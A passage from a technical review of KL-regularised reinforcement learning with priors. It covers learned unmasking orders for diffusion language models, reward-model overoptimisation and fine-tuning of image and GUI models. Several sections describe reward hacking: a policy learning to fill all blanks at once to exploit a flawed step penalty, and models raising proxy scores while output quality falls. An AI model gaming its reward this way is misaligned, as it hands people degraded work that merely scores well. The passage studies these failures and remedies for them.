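Recent methods adjust the constraint as they learn. *OPRIDE* (2026), which learns from stored data and people's preferences, lowers the discount factor for the data points where its estimates of future reward vary most. The shrinkage formula likewise puts more weight on the prior where $\sigma^2$ is large. *A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a discount factor for language models that learn from both reward and imitation. The program can calculate the divergence from the imitated model exactly at the current word, but it has to sample it at later words, and the noise grows with the length of the text. Discounting the later divergences reduces the noise but adds some bias.

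Other methods let the prior improve. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner as the prior. The planner tries out many sequences of actions in a learned model of the world and favours those that earn the most reward. A KL penalty keeps the learned policy close to the planner. The policy also supplies actions for the planner to try, so the planner improves as the policy does.

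Their framework includes two earlier methods at its extremes. TD-MPC2 has no penalty, while BMPC trains the policy only to match the planner. The table shows the average return over the middle half of the results, with five runs per task:

| Method | Penalty strength | Simulated dogs and humanoids | Harder humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0 | 886 | 255 |
| New method | 0.1 | 940 | 532 |
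| New method | 1 | 939 | 723 |
| New method | 9 | 938 | 744 |
| BMPC | Matching only | 936 | 590 |

On the harder tasks, the intermediate strengths of 1 and 9 did best, as the shrinkage formula would predict. The 95 per cent intervals are wide, from 261 to 868 for BMPC and from 438 to 912 for a strength of 9. The difference is clearer on some individual tasks, such as one that involves walking between poles, where TD-MPC2 scored 142, BMPC 775 and the new method 960 at a strength of 1. The version of BMPC tested also estimates future reward slightly differently, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. As with the racing car, each policy was tested on the task it trained on.

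A changing prior can add variance of its own. Methods that use a planner as the prior store its past outputs and reuse them to save computation, so the policy may have to match several outdated plans for the same situation. Serra-Gomez and colleagues trained a separate network to summarise the stored plans and kept the policy close to that network instead. On average this did about as well as using the stored plans directly, and better on some tasks.

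The bakery formula can allow for an unreliable prior. If the prior has variance $\tau^2$ as well as bias $b$, and its errors are independent of the learner's, the best weight becomes

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + b^2 + \tau^2}.$$

Raising $\tau^2$ from 0 to 3, with $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $b = 1$, lowers the best weight from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises the lowest achievable error from 0.8 to 2. A rule that people wrote without using the training data has $\tau^2 = 0$, but a frozen learned model has $\tau^2 > 0$ because it has errors from its own training sample. A hand-built rule can therefore be the better prior even when its bias is larger, provided that the learned model's variance exceeds the difference in squared bias.

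## Evidence from text generation: the order in which words are filled in

A hand-built rule has no errors from fitting a training sample, but it is a useful prior only if good policies lie close to it. The confidence rule for masked diffusion language models is a convenient test case because it is simple and works well, and several groups have trained policies to replace it. Some kept the learned policy close to the rule, and others did not constrain it.

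### How the model fills in blanks

A masked diffusion model learns to fill in missing words. For each training text, a program picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1, blanks out each word with probability $t$, and adjusts the model to give more probability to the missing words. To write an answer, the model starts from a row of blanks, 128 or 256 in most of these studies. At each step, an unmasking rule chooses which blanks to fill, and the model usually writes its most likely word in each. Words already in place never change. Filling several blanks per step is faster than filling one, so researchers usually report the number of steps along with the accuracy.

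If the model's probabilities were exactly right and it drew words from them one at a time, the order would make no difference. The probability of two words together is the same whichever comes first:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2).$$

Order therefore matters because the model makes errors, as Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion*. A row of 128 words has $2^{128}$ possible patterns of blanks, and no model handles them all equally well. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that some patterns pose problems that no fast algorithm can solve in general. A good order keeps the model on the patterns it handles well. In the puzzle about Robert and Tom, for example, the first house is easier to start with than the second.

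Filling several blanks at once causes another kind of error, because the model picks the word for each blank independently of the others. Suppose the model gives pizza and hamburgers equal probability at both houses. If it draws both foods at once, the two men have the same favourite food half the time, which the puzzle forbids. If it draws them one after the other, the second draw can depend on the first.

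Hong and colleagues show two ways the confidence rule fails on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. In one puzzle, the rule chose a reasonable cell but the model wrote the wrong digit, which spoiled the remaining steps. In another, the rule chose a cell whose digit the clues did not yet determine. The digit broke no Sudoku rule at that point, but it left no valid way to finish the grid. Their learned policy solved both puzzles because it tended to start with cells whose digits the clues already determined.

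### The hand-built rules

The confidence rule fills the blank where the model's most likely word has the highest probability, while the margin rule fills the blank where that word has the largest lead over the second most likely. Suppose the two most likely words have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 at one blank, and 0.40 and 0.05 at another. The confidence rule fills the first blank, while the margin rule fills the second, where the lead is 0.35 rather than 0.05. A third rule fills the blank with the lowest entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all words.

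The threshold rule, from a method called Fast-dLLM, fills every blank where the model's confidence is above a set level, such as 0.9. If no blank qualifies, it fills the one with the highest confidence. It therefore fills in text faster where the model's confidence is higher.

People usually combine these rules with left-to-right blocks. The model must finish the first 32 words, say, before it can start on the next 32. This is a hard restriction on the order, and it can matter more than the choice of rule within a block. Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, measured the effect with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the same text model that Hong and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K questions answered correctly when the model fills 256 blanks one at a time:

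| Rule | Blocks of 32 | No blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.6 | 51.6 |
| Highest confidence | 79.5 | 33.6 |
| Largest margin | 78.8 | 34.6 |

Without blocks, the confidence rule did much worse than a random order. Its score also fell as the number of steps increased, from 43.6 per cent with 32 steps to 33.6 per cent with 256. Jazbec and colleagues attribute this to the padding that follows the end of a short text. Training on this padding made LLaDA overconfident about it, so the confidence-based rules often fill in the end of the answer first and work backwards.

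The confidence rule is also sensitive to random noise in the scores. Mohamud and colleagues tested the rules on Sudoku with a small model of six million parameters. The confidence rule did better than the margin rule without noise, but with noise it solved 18.7 per cent of puzzles while the margin rule solved 91.5 per cent. So whether the confidence rule is a good prior depends on details, such as blocks and noise, that people may not consider part of the rule.

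### A learned order held close to the confidence rule

Before training a policy, Hong and colleagues checked that better orders existed. For each GSM8K test question, they had the model try ten orders, at each step filling in a blank chosen at random from the five it was most confident about. At least one of the ten answers was correct for more than 92 per cent of questions, while the confidence rule, with its single order, answered 68.4 per cent correctly. The 92 per cent is an optimistic upper bound, because identifying which of the ten orders worked requires the answer key.

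Their policy is a network of 134 million parameters that reads the text model's internal features and its highest word probabilities. They trained it with three reference policies, all based on confidence:

| Reference policy | Penalty | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence rule itself | Cross-entropy | Network trained to imitate the rule |
| A randomised confidence rule | KL divergence | Network trained to imitate the rule |
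| An even choice among the five most confident blanks | KL divergence, with all other blanks forbidden | Random weights |

The third version needs no imitation stage, because an untrained network that can choose only among five blanks already chooses roughly evenly. On Sudoku, the confidence rule itself was the best reference policy. On GSM8K, the top-five version was best. Hong and colleagues therefore used the confidence rule for two kinds of logic puzzle, Sudoku and Zebra (larger relatives of the two-house puzzle), and the top-five version for two sets of maths questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

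| Test | Random | Margin | Entropy | Confidence | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 61.6 | 71.3 | 67.1 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Zebra | 33.9 | 34.6 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | 61.2 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| MATH-500 | 19.6 | 28.4 | 26.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |

Only the Sudoku gain is large. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the gain of 1.9 points is about 25 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On MATH-500, the learned policy got six more questions right than the confidence rule and the same number as the margin rule. Hong and colleagues also saved the policy every 100 steps and reported the best accuracy, which gives the learned policy an advantage over rules that were scored only once. Runs on the maths questions lasted up to 10,000 updates, so there could be as many as 100 versions to pick from.

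The gains persisted under two changes to the set-up. The main experiments gave partial credit, rewarding the share of cells filled correctly on Sudoku and adding a bonus for likely wording on maths questions. With an all-or-nothing reward, accuracy was 80.1 per cent on Sudoku and 70.1 per cent on GSM8K. In another experiment, the text model was first improved by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, and an unmasking policy was then trained for it. With the improved model, the learned policy scored 76.4 per cent and the confidence rule 75.1 per cent.

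Hong and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the trained policy earns more reward than its reference policy and produces texts closer to the true distribution of answers. The proof assumes the policy can reach any reweighting of the finished texts, but a policy that only chooses the order can't always do that. If a text has one blank left, for example, every policy must fill that blank next, so none can improve on the reference. The theorem therefore supports starting from a good heuristic only in an ideal case, and the evidence for real text models has to come from the experiments.

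### With and without the penalty

Hong and colleagues also compared training with and without the penalty on Sudoku and GSM8K. On Sudoku, both runs started from the same imitation stage, and one added the cross-entropy penalty. On GSM8K, both runs started from random weights, with the network choosing among the five blanks where the model was most confident, and one added the KL penalty. On both tasks, the run with the penalty reached higher accuracy in training.

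A penalty cannot raise the highest training reward a policy could reach, so the runs without it must have failed to find the best policy. The penalty made optimisation more reliable. Hong and colleagues do not report accuracy on new questions for the runs without the penalty, so it isn't clear whether the penalty also affected the generalisation gap.

Hong and colleagues' training curves show that, at similar average rewards, attempts at the same question differed more from one another in the penalised runs. This matters because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between those attempts. If a policy settles on a single order and the text model always writes its most likely word, all the attempts are identical and training stops, even if the order is poor. Hong and colleagues think the penalty helped on Sudoku by pulling the policy back towards other confident cells before this could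 happen, and on GSM8K by keeping the policy from committing early to one path.

The GSM8K runs provide little evidence about the confidence ranking itself, because both were limited to the five most confident blanks and the penalty only pushed the policy towards choosing evenly among them. The penalty was therefore an entropy bonus within those five blanks, much like the bonus that improved generalisation in the CoinRun game.

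The penalty was also stronger than it appears from its setting of $\beta = 10^{-4}$. Hong and colleagues write the objective with the reward averaged over the steps and the divergence summed over them. For a 128-word answer, this is equivalent to a strength of about 0.013 on the whole attempt. A policy that always followed one fixed order within the permitted five would have a divergence of about 193 from an even choice, giving a penalty of about 2.5. If half the attempts at a question succeed, GRPO's scaling puts successes and failures 2 apart, so the penalty for a completely fixed order is larger than the benefit of a correct answer.

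Hong and colleagues also trained a network from random weights with no penalty or restriction. Their best constrained versions beat it in training accuracy by at least two points on Sudoku and three on GSM8K. The networks differed in several ways, including their starting point, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

### Why the top-five restriction won on GSM8K and lost on Sudoku

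Hong and colleagues suggest that restricting the choice to five blanks makes learning more stable when there are many blanks. Counting the possible orders supports this. A Sudoku puzzle with eight empty cells can be filled in 40,320 orders, and the restriction still allows 15,000 of them, so it hardly simplifies the search. But for a block of 32 blanks in a maths answer, it removes nearly all the orders.

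The restriction also prevents the policy from filling blanks where the model is unsure. On Sudoku, the policy without the restriction did better, and Hong and colleagues infer that filling a low-confidence cell sometimes helps. The restriction may have made the search only slightly easier on Sudoku, while on GSM8K the easier search outweighed the loss of options. This explanation is a conjecture, since Hong and colleagues did not vary the number of blanks within one task.

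In an appendix, Hong and colleagues rewarded the policy for text to which a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, assigned high probability, rather than for correct answers. They used GSM8K and Natural Questions, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and the reward rose throughout training on both. On GSM8K, the policy answered 70.5 per cent of questions correctly, against 68.2 for the confidence rule. These results show that the method works with a different reward, but they are only weak evidence on generalisation, because Hong and colleagues give no held-out score for Natural Questions and trained no unconstrained policy for comparison.

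### Policies trained without a penalty

Jazbec and colleagues trained unmasking policies from random weights with no penalty. Their network has only 300,000 parameters. It receives the model's confidence at each position, which positions are still blank, and the step number. It gives each blank its own probability of being filled at that step, so the number of words written per step can vary, as it does under the threshold rule.

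To make the policy fast as well as accurate, they multiply the score for a correct answer by a factor that falls with the number of steps:

$$R = r \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{steps used}}{\text{maximum steps}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With 64 steps out of a possible 256, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.75 at $\alpha = 1$ but only 0.06 at $\alpha = 10$. An earlier version of the reward subtracted a penalty for each step instead. When every attempt at a question was wrong, the fastest one had a positive advantage, and the policy exploited this flaw by learning to fill all the blanks at once. Multiplying the correctness reward by a speed factor fixed the problem, because a wrong answer receives no reward however fast it is.

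The table compares the learned policies with the threshold rule on GSM8K. Each column groups results that used similar numbers of steps:

| Policy | 10–16 steps | 44–52 steps | 82–93 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule, blocks of 32 | 17.5 | 76.6 | 79.7 |
| Learned, blocks of 32 | 35.2 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| Threshold rule, no blocks | 19.6 | 35.9 | 33.0 |
| Learned, no blocks | 48.3 | 56.1 | 61.8 |

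Within blocks, the learned policy did no better than the threshold rule unless there were very few steps. Jazbec and colleagues suggest that the rule may be close to the best possible there. The learned policy reached the same accuracy but filled neighbouring blanks together only about 20 per cent of the time, against about 65 per cent for the rule. It also spread its steps evenly over the blocks, while the rule spent most of them on the early ones. So a policy can behave quite differently from a heuristic and be just as good. A strict penalty for departing from the threshold rule would have discouraged this policy without improving accuracy.

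With very few steps, the learned policy was clearly better. It wrote most of the response quickly and slowed down in the final block, where the model usually writes the numerical answer.

Removing the blocks had opposite effects at small and large budgets. With about ten steps, the policy without blocks did better, probably because eight blocks need at least eight steps and leave almost no choice about how to use the rest. With 80 or more steps, the policy without blocks scored 18 points lower than the policy restricted to them. A policy without blocks can still fill the blanks block by block, so the best such policy must be at least as good as the best one with blocks. The lower score therefore means that training failed to find the best policy without blocks.

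This failure is unlikely to be overfitting, because Jazbec and colleagues used each of about 15,000 training questions only once, so the policy could not memorise answers through repetition. They attribute the failure to a lack of exploration. A random policy that fills 256 blanks one at a time goes from left to right about once in $10^{507}$ attempts, and reinforcement learning cannot reward an order that the policy never tries. The blocks therefore improved accuracy on new questions by making good orders easier to find.

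### Steering with the rule's own attempts

If the problem is that none of the attempts used in training follow a good order, adding one that does should help. Jazbec and colleagues did this with a method they call expert steering, which adds one attempt by the threshold rule, working in blocks of 32, to each group of eight attempts by the policy. Suppose a correct attempt earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and speed doesn't count. If the policy gets two of its eight attempts right and the rule also succeeds, the group's average reward is 3/9. The rule's attempt then has an advantage of 1 − 3/9 = 0.67, so training makes its choices more likely. If instead the policy gets all eight right and the rule fails, the rule's attempt has an advantage of 0 − 8/9 = −0.89, and training makes its choices less likely.

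Steering made the policy that was not restricted to blocks perform nearly as well as the best policies that work in blocks. The steered policy answered 77.2 per cent of GSM8K questions correctly in about 70 steps. It filled the blanks roughly from left to right, whereas the policy without steering filled them in a nearly random order.

But steering made training unstable. Several settings of $\alpha$ that should have given different speeds led to almost the same policy. Jazbec and colleagues also had to tighten the clipping on each update from 50 per cent to 20.

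Unlike a fixed prior, steering has an influence that depends on how well the policy is doing. It moves the policy toward the rule only while the rule does better than the group's average, and it has no influence once training ends. Its success shows that a heuristic can help by supplying good examples, even without a lasting constraint.

### New subjects, models and lengths

A learned policy, unlike a hand-built rule, may depend on features of its training questions. When Jazbec and colleagues moved policies trained with LLaDA to Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model, all but the fastest worked nearly as well as the threshold rule. The fastest lost its advantage, apparently because it had adapted to details of LLaDA's confidence levels. Policies trained without blocks on rows of 256 blanks also kept their accuracy on rows of 512, while the hand-built rules got worse.

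The policies transferred less well from maths to programming. Those trained on maths questions did worse than the threshold rule on code, especially on a set of programming tasks called HumanEval. Training on programming tasks instead narrowed the gap. Because programming is a different kind of task, the shortfall doesn't show that the policies had memorised their maths questions. It does illustrate an advantage of a hand-built rule, although the rule also needs some tuning, since the best threshold differed between maths and code. Jazbec and colleagues didn't train any policy with a penalty, so they could not test whether staying close to the rule would have helped with code.

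The policy's limited inputs also constrain it. It cannot read the text, so it couldn't learn a habit such as starting with the third blank whenever a puzzle mentions Robert, unless the confidences revealed the name. The policy did slightly worse when it was given the 50 highest word probabilities at each blank instead of only the top one. A version that read the text model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its word probabilities, did worse still and was less stable in training.

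The version with hidden states also had 300 million parameters, a thousand times as many as the original, so its size may have been the problem. Sakurai and colleagues tested the effect of the inputs by changing only them and keeping the rest of the network the same. Hidden states alone were again a poor input, but hidden states together with confidence were better than confidence alone at high accuracy. On GSM8K, the policy with both inputs needed 42.1 steps to reach 98 per cent of the accuracy achieved by filling one blank at a time in order of confidence, while the policy with confidence alone needed 52.9. The benefit was less consistent on other tests. Sakurai and colleagues trained their policies to imitate good decisions rather than to earn reward, so their results apply only indirectly to reinforcement learning.

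### Staying on the rule's path

Sakurai and colleagues also compared a looser and a stricter way of imitating the threshold rule. In both, they let the rule write an answer and recorded every step, then trained a policy to reach the same answer in fewer steps. The looser way allows the policy to fill any blank where the model's current guess matches the final answer. The stricter way allows it to fill a set of blanks only if the result is a half-filled text that the rule itself produced along the way.

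Suppose the rule fills blanks A, B and C in that order, and the model would at first guess A and C correctly but B wrongly. The looser method lets the policy fill A and C together. The stricter method lets it fill only A, because the rule never produced a text with C filled and B still blank. Filling in a correct word too early can do harm because it changes what the model predicts for other blanks. Of the blanks that the looser method lets the policy fill, 28.7 per cent would lead to a text that the rule never produced.

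The stricter method was more accurate for the same number of steps, mainly when there were few steps. Collecting examples from every step of the rule's path, rather than only from the steps a faster policy would visit, made no real difference on GSM8K. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, it cut the number of steps needed to reach the 98 per cent target from 64.8 to 48.6, although the policies had trained only on maths. Staying close to a hand-built rule thus helped on new kinds of question, but this evidence comes from imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and Sakurai and colleagues did not compare rewards on the training questions.

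Their final policy combined the stricter method with both inputs. It beat the threshold rule on GSM8K, and on MATH-500 and HumanEval it reached moderate accuracy in fewer steps. The hand-built rules were better at the highest accuracy levels. On HumanEval, only the threshold rule and an entropy-based rule reached 98 per cent of the accuracy achieved by filling in one word at a time. The policy still worked when either the subject or the length of the text changed, but it did worse than the hand-built rules when both changed.

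### Where learning beats the rules outright

The clearest wins for learned policies are on logic puzzles, where there is a definite best order to find. Mohamud and colleagues trained a small network on texts with known answers to pick blanks where the model was likely to be right. If $q(i)$ is the probability of picking blank $i$, and $p_i(x_i^*)$ is the text model's probability for the correct word there, their training minimises

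$$\sum_i q(i)\,\big[-\log p_i(x_i^*)\big],$$

apart from a weight that depends on how much of the text is blank. The lowest value comes from always picking the blank where the model gives the correct word the highest probability. The network can't see the correct word, so it has to learn which blanks tend to be safe. *Where-to-Unmask* (2026) takes a similar approach, computing versions of the confidence and margin scores from the correct answer and using them to teach a better order.

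With noise in the scores, Mohamud and colleagues' policy solved 93.8 per cent of Sudoku puzzles, against 91.5 per cent for the margin rule. On 3-SAT, a logic problem about satisfying many small conditions at once, it solved 89.0 per cent, against 88.3 per cent. Giving the text model the same amount of extra training instead barely changed the Sudoku results. A policy that could see the correct answers solved every Sudoku puzzle and 93.9 per cent of the 3-SAT problems, so a better order could still improve results on 3-SAT.

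The results for ordinary text were mixed. When LLaDA-8B wrote one word per step, the learned policy beat the confidence rule on three of six tests, tied on one and lost on two. One loss was on questions about a conversation, where it scored 78.8 and the rule scored 80.5. When the model wrote four words per step, the policy did better relative to the rule on four of the six tests. With a smaller model for writing code, the policy beat the rule on three of four tests, but by no more than 1.3 points, and the margins of error were up to three points.

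Learning an order therefore helps most when the hand-built rule is clearly wrong about something, as on Sudoku, in text generated without blocks, or with very few steps. With blocks and enough steps, the rule is hard to improve on, and keeping a learned policy close to it would do little harm.

### Training reward and held-out reward together

A direct test of the claim would train an unmasking policy with and without a fixed heuristic prior and report its reward on both training and new questions. None of these studies does this. Hong and colleagues switch their penalty off but report only training results.

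The nearest thing to such a test is in Singh and Belilovsky (2026), *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*. They used reinforcement learning to improve LLaDA-8B itself rather than a separate unmasking policy. During training, the model chooses which blanks to fill at random, favouring those where it is more confident. Normally, training improves only the words and leaves the order to this randomised confidence rule. In two other versions, they trained the order as well, either through the model's own confidences or through a separate small network. They then tested every version on new questions, using the plain confidence rule within blocks:

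| How training treats the order | Accuracy on new GSM8K questions |
|---|---|
| Left to the confidence rule | 89.1 |
| Trained through the model's confidences | 87.7 |
| Trained through a separate network | 88.6 |

Leaving the order to the rule did best, but the differences are small. With 1,319 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and each score is the best of about 36 checks during training. Singh and Belilovsky plot the training reward but give no numbers for it, so we can't compare generalisation gaps. The rule isn't quite fixed, because the confidences it ranks change as the model trains. The test always uses the confidence rule, so it measures how training the order affects the model's words but doesn't evaluate the learned order itself.

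Singh and Belilovsky also varied how closely the order followed confidence during training. A nearly random order earned the lowest training reward but the highest accuracy on new questions, 89.3 per cent against 89.1 with their usual setting. The difference is only about three questions. The better score also came from following the confidence rule less closely in training, which is the opposite of holding the model close to a fixed heuristic. The training reward was low because the model had to write its answers in a poor order, and the test removed that handicap by going back to the confidence rule.

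## Evidence from fine-tuning with a frozen reference model

The work on unmasking never compared how policies trained with and without the KL penalty perform on new questions. Researchers who fine-tune large pretrained models have made this comparison several times. They use the same penalty, but their reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model itself.

Unlike a hand-built rule, a frozen copy of the original model has errors from its own training, but it also contains far more knowledge. A language model can already write grammatical sentences and follow instructions, so keeping the fine-tuned model close to the frozen copy protects skills that the reward does not measure.

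Many of these training sets hold tens of thousands of prompts, which makes memorising harder, and the reward is often a flawed proxy. So when the penalty helps, it may often be protecting against flaws in the reward rather than improving generalisation.

### How the penalty became standard and then lost favour

The penalty became common through work on dialogue and summarisation. Jaques and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on recorded conversations and penalised them for diverging from a language model of human dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise text, using predicted human preference as the reward, and varied the strength of the penalty. As the models moved further from their starting point, people at first liked their summaries more and then less, while the predicted preference kept rising.

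Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. The policy earned its reward from a small model (the proxy), and the large model supplied the true reward. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward closely followed

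$$d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each proxy. This curve rises to a peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and then falls.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty gives a better policy at the same distance from the initial policy. Penalised policies had a higher proxy reward at a given distance, but their true reward was not measurably higher. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, because it only kept the policy from moving too far. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

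Developers of reasoning models then began to compute the reward with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, which is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, note that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a penalty of only $\beta = 0.001$, and that DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO from 2025, dropped it. DAPO's developers argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that a rule-based checker removes the main reason for the penalty, and that training without a frozen copy saves memory and computation.

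### Image models that exploit their reward

Rewards for image generation are still flawed proxies. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, used GRPO to fine-tune an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on one proxy at a time. One proxy, GenEval, checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers and positions. Another checks whether the words in the picture match the prompt. Neither detects a blurred background. He and colleagues therefore also scored the images with measures that were not part of the reward, such as HPSv3 and PickScore, two models that predict which images people prefer. The table shows the results of training on GenEval for 2,000 steps:

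| Training | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| Plain penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| Selective penalty | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, the model scored high on the proxy but produced noisy, less varied images that scored worse than the original model's on both preference measures. The plain penalty lowered the proxy score by 13 points and raised HPSv3 above the original model's score. When the reward was for rendering text, the penalty lowered the proxy score by six points, from 0.92 to 0.86, and raised HPSv3 from 8.32 to 9.89.

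On new test prompts, the penalised model still had the lower proxy score, so the penalty did not improve generalisation under the training reward. It instead protected against a flawed proxy, improving the images by a different measure.

The selective penalty is an attempt to get this protection without the cost. For each image, He and colleagues compute its win rate $w$, the share of other images in the batch that it beats, under the proxy and under two general measures of image quality. They then calculate

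$$U = w_{\text{proxy}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2).$$

An image that scores higher than 95 per cent of the batch on the proxy, but only 20 and 30 per cent on the other two measures, has $U = 0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$. A value this large suggests that the image's proxy score is too high. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the highest $U$, about 10 per cent of the batch.

The program also replaces the frozen reference model with a copy of the current one whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of updates. This stops the penalty from growing until it dominates the reward, but the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model. A third change favours variety by multiplying the advantage of each good image by its distance from the most similar image in its group.

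With all three changes, the model matched the proxy score of unpenalised training and kept most of the image quality. Some quality was still lost, as it scored lower on HPSv3 and PickScore than the model trained with the plain penalty. HPSv3 and PickScore are fairer tests than the two measures that determine $U$, although He and colleagues list all four as unseen.

A counting experiment tested new cases more directly. He and colleagues trained the model to draw between one and nine objects and tested it on ten and eleven, which the original model drew correctly only 1 per cent of the time:

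| Training | 1–9 objects (trained) | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| Plain penalty, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| Plain penalty, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| Selective penalty | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The plain penalty lowered accuracy on the trained range without raising it on the new numbers. This task rewards outputs that the reference rarely produces, which a KL penalty penalises most. The selective version did better on ten objects, but it differs from plain training in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much penalising selectively helped.

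### Predicting success on live tasks

A reward can also be flawed because it rejects good actions. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on recorded steps to operate phones and websites from screenshots. The model sees a screen, proposes an action, and earns reward if the action matches the recorded one. A match is reliable evidence that the action is good, but an action that doesn't match may be good too. For example, a person can often reach the same page through a menu or a search box, but the recording contains only one of these routes.

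Yang and colleagues first trained the models to imitate the recordings and then used GRPO with a KL penalty. They tested the models on new recorded screens, where the score again measures matching, and on live phone tasks, where the score is whether the model completes the task. The table gives results for a model with three billion parameters:

| Penalty strength β | Correct actions on new screens (%) | Live phone tasks completed (%) |
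|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8 | 21.7 |
| 0.001 | 55.8 | 25.2 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 | 21.7 |
| 0.05 | 49.8 | 20.0 |

Training reward was about the same with and without the penalty. Without it, performance on both tests fell later in training while training reward kept rising. Among these studies, the result on new screens is the best evidence that a frozen reference can improve generalisation, because the score there measures much the same thing as the training reward. But since the penalty did not lower training reward, the result does not show that a frozen reference can improve generalisation even when it lowers training reward.

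The differences are also fairly small. With 398 new screens, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The gain on live tasks is about four tasks out of 115. The pattern was similar without the imitation stage, where the penalty raised accuracy on new screens from 50.5 to 57.0 per cent. On a separate test with recorded web pages, however, the weak penalty lowered accuracy from 43.8 to 42.7 per cent.

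The penalty also made scores on recorded screens a better guide to success on live tasks. Yang and colleagues compared the two scores for models saved at different points in training. The correlation was 0.89 for models trained with a penalty and 0.63 for those trained without one. This is useful because live testing is slow and expensive.

They explain the difference with a lower bound on the probability $J$ of completing a live task of at most $H$ steps:

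$$J \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta).$$

Here $M$ is the probability of matching the recorded action, and $\eta$ is the probability of choosing a good action that the recording does not credit. $C$ measures how much more often the policy reaches some screen in live use than that screen occurs in the recordings. With $H = 10$, $C = 1$, $M = 0.90$ and $\eta = 0.08$, the policy completes at least 80 per cent of tasks. If $C$ rises to 2, the guarantee falls to 60 per cent, although the score on recorded screens is unchanged. A policy that stays near the reference can change $C$ and $\eta$ only by a limited amount, so $M$ should predict $J$ more reliably.

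This explains the direction of the effect but not its size. At the accuracies in the table, the bound would usually be below zero. The limit on $C$ is also very loose, because it depends on the rarest screen in the data. With 40,000 equally common screens, ten steps and a KL divergence of at most 0.02 at each step, $C$ could rise by as much as 80,000 and stay within the limit.

### Anchoring a diffusion language model

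Most of these methods subtract a penalty from the reward. In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) instead train the policy to match the one that maximises the penalised reward, which is the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. They applied this method, TraFL, to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the text model from the unmasking experiments.

For each answer $y$ that the model produces, training reduces the square of

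$$\delta = \log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \log Z,$$

which is zero when the answer has the right probability. (Ahmadi and colleagues write the strength the other way round, so their β multiplies the reward.) Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. Then $Z = 0.8 + 0.2e^2 = 2.28$, and the best policy is correct 65 per cent of the time. Before training, $\delta$ is −1.18 for every correct answer and 0.82 for every wrong one, so training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. It stops pushing once $\delta$ reaches zero.

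Computing $Z$ would mean scoring every possible answer, so a small network learns to predict it for each question. The exact probability of an answer also can't be computed in practice, so Ahmadi and colleagues approximate it by blanking out random words in the finished answer and averaging the log-probabilities the model gives those words.

They want to prevent a failure they call trajectory locking. When several orders lead to the same text, training favours the one it samples most, much as in Barzdukas and colleagues' account of equally rewarded policies. In theory, the frozen reference prevents this by fixing the proportions between those orders. But the approximation compares only finished texts, so it does not directly preserve the variety of orders.

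The researchers trained separate models on GSM8K, MATH and a collection of programming tasks, with exact rewards for correct answers or passing code. They then tested the models on collections that were not part of training. The scores are the percentage of problems solved by at least one of five attempts:

| Held-out test | Answer length | Original model | TraFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 256 | 53.8 | 62.6 |
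| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 512 | 61.4 | 66.3 |

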